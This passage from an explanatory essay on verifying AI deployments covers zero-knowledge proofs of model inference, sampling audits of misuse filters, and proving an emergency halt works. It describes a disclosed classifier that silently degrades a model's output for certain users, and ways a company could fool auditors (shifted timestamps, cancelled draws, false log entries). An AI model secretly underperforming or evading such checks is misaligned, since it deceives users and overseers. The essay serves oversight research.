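where a semicolon starts a new row. The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and treats them as a column r. Multiplying B by r gives (28, 38), and multiplying A by that gives (104, 236). But multiplying the claimed answer by r gives (104, 239), so the claim is false. The last entry should be 50.

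Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns each takes a trillion steps by the standard method, while this check takes about 300 million. A false answer passes only if the random numbers cancel the error, and choosing them from a large enough range makes that extremely unlikely. The checker has to see the matrices to do this, but zero-knowledge systems run a comparable check on committed values, which are masked so that the checker learns nothing about them.

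*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed publishing a model's benchmark results with zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that need no back-and-forth between the two sides. The main obstacle was the amount of computation required. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best such methods were still thousands of times slower than using a model normally.

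Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presented FlashProve, a much faster prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first commits to the weights. For each request, it then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights generated the response. The customer can check the proof using the commitment and an ordinary computer, and learns only that the claim is true.

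Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026) reports the measurements in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100, a high-end graphics processor, generates proofs for about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving takes about 72 times as much processor time as running the model, or 94 times at the heaviest load.

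An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove a 1,000-token calculation with the same model and 17.7 hours to check the proof, according to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). The proof took up 93.6 gigabytes. The hardware and exact tasks differed, so the comparison is imprecise, but the improvement is very large.

Proving every response is still infeasible, because a company that serves its customers with 1,000 graphics processors would need another 72,000. If it proved one response in a thousand, it would need only 72 more, an extra 7 per cent. OpenAI already spends proportionally more than that on monitoring, so that cost is within what a developer will pay for safety.

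FlashProve addresses the question of whether the product an evaluator examined is the one in use, which British inspectors could not settle for Huawei's equipment. An evaluator with FlashProve could test a model, note its commitment and later check that customers' answers come from the same weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants found this use technically tractable and commercially attractive, since it would also help a developer detect tampering by its own staff. Сизов reported that no laboratory, including Anthropic, plans to deploy FlashProve.

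### What a valid proof can miss

Claude helped to build FlashProve. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the team wrote proofs of the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Pogorelec noted that Anthropic does not promise the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The Lean proofs do not cover the program that generates FlashProve's own proofs. A mistake in that program should not make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the model's weights.

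In spring 2026, a zero-knowledge proof from Google's quantum computing group failed in a more instructive way. The group had designed a circuit that would let an early quantum computer break elliptic-curve keys in as little as nine minutes. Instead of publishing the circuit, it published a proof that a certain program had simulated the circuit, found its answers correct on 9,024 random inputs, and counted the resources it needed. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm forged a proof of a better result, for a circuit that appeared to need none of the most resource-intensive operations but actually used almost six million.

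Trail of Bits found bugs in the program that did the counting, but did not break the cryptography. The proof correctly showed that this faulty program had produced the stated output. Google has since repaired the program, and the episode did not affect Google's scientific claims. Outsiders could find the bugs because Google had published the program and kept only the circuit secret. An AI company that hid both its control and the program that tests it would lose this outside check.

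A proof can also cover too little of the system. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a feature that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026. A classifier running on top of Claude Fable would silently make the model perform worse if it detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models. A proof about Fable's weights alone would not show whether that classifier was running. The same goes for a misuse filter, so the company would have to commit to the filter as well and prove its output separately. That should take less compute than proving the main model's output, because a filter is usually a much smaller model.

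### Checking a filter with 300 records

An evaluator often needs to know only whether a control covers nearly everything, and a random sample can answer that at little cost. Suppose that 1 per cent of a company's traffic bypasses its misuse filter. A randomly chosen record has a 0.99 probability of being in order, so 300 of them are all in order with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The chance of finding at least one bypass is therefore

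1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The size of the gap matters a great deal, but the company's total traffic hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of traffic that bypasses the filter | Chance that 300 records reveal it | Records needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Almost certain | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 95 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 26 per cent | 2,995 |
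| 0.01 per cent | 3 per cent | 29,956 |

If none of 300 sampled requests escapes the filter, that is good evidence that less than 1 per cent of all requests do. On a service with a million requests a day, several thousand could still escape every day.

The calculation works only if the log is complete. Even a huge sample from the filter's own log would have missed Anthropic's eleven-month gap, so the log has to come from the servers that run the model, and someone has to check that it leaves nothing out. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes resource accounting for this sort of purpose. An inspector can compare the computation the chips performed with what the logged requests would have needed, and ask about any difference.

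The company also must not be able to influence the sample. It should commit to the whole log before anyone draws the record numbers, or it could alter the 300 records it knows the evaluator will ask for. The numbers should come from a source that neither side controls. For example, each side can commit to a random number, and then both can reveal their numbers and add them. The first draw has to be final. If the company could find excuses to cancel draws it disliked, it would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one clean sample in twenty draws, even with a bypass rate of 1 per cent.

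The records could still be false, since a company could write "filter passed" beside a request that the filter never processed. A zero-knowledge proof for each sampled record would show that it is true without requiring the evaluator to read customers' conversations. Proving every record would take too much computation, but proving a sample is feasible. At FlashProve's speeds, 300 proofs of 1,024 tokens would take one graphics processor about 47 minutes to generate and an evaluator about 85 minutes to check, and they would fill 5.6 gigabytes. These figures are for a 400-billion-parameter model, so a filter should need less.

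The same idea can reduce the computation needed for a single proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and reveals only a few that the checker picks at random. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. A provider that cheats may pass any one check, but is more likely to be caught as the number of requests grows.

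### The 35-second halt

OpenAI's claim that Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds combines several statements, and the tools help with some much more than others.

| Part of the claim | What could help to prove it | What an outsider would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The servers run the permission check that the evaluator inspected | An attestation from each server | The hardware vendor; the list of servers |
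| The check refuses a job marked as terminated | An agreed test in an enclave, or a zero-knowledge proof of the program's output | The choice of test cases |
| Past halts took 35 seconds or less | Commitments to the log of orders and outputs, with a proof about the longest delay | The clocks; the completeness of the log |
| Servers refuse all requests when Control Room fails | A drill on servers that attest to their software | The resemblance between the drill and a real failure |
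| No job can reach a model without passing the check | Encrypted weights that only approved servers can unlock | The absence of unencrypted copies |
| A monitor notices trouble and someone orders a halt in time | None of these tools | Nearly everything |

The timing is hard to prove because a company could make its halts appear faster by recording each order a few seconds late, and a commitment would only preserve the wrong time. An evaluator can avoid this by giving the order personally, at a moment they choose, and timing the halt themselves. These tests would interrupt real research jobs, so OpenAI might reasonably limit how often they happen.

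The most valuable claim to prove is that every route to the model passes through the permission check, since the other claims would not matter if the company had forgotten a route. An evaluator cannot establish this by checking the company's list of routes, because the list may be missing one. But if the weights stay encrypted and the key goes only to servers whose attestation shows that they run the permission check, a server on a forgotten route cannot run the model. Anthropic has worked with Pattern Labs on similar tools, called Confidential Inference, in which encrypted data is readable only inside servers verified as trustworthy. Proving the claim this way would require a developer to rebuild part of its infrastructure, and a single unencrypted copy of the weights left on an old machine would defeat it.

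### Choosing the test

Suppose OpenAI gave a cryptographically sound proof that Control Room had stopped 300 randomly chosen jobs within 35 seconds. In most of those jobs, nothing would have resisted the halt, and the sample might include no case like the failure of September 2026. The mechanism could therefore still fail in such a case, even though the proof was valid.

Commitments, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can prove that someone ran a stated test on a stated system, but not that it was the right test. Warhead inspectors face the same difficulty, because comparing a warhead with a reference warhead means little unless they chose the reference well. Choosing a good test for an AI control requires knowing how the control works and where it is likely to break, which are the details the proof is designed to hide.
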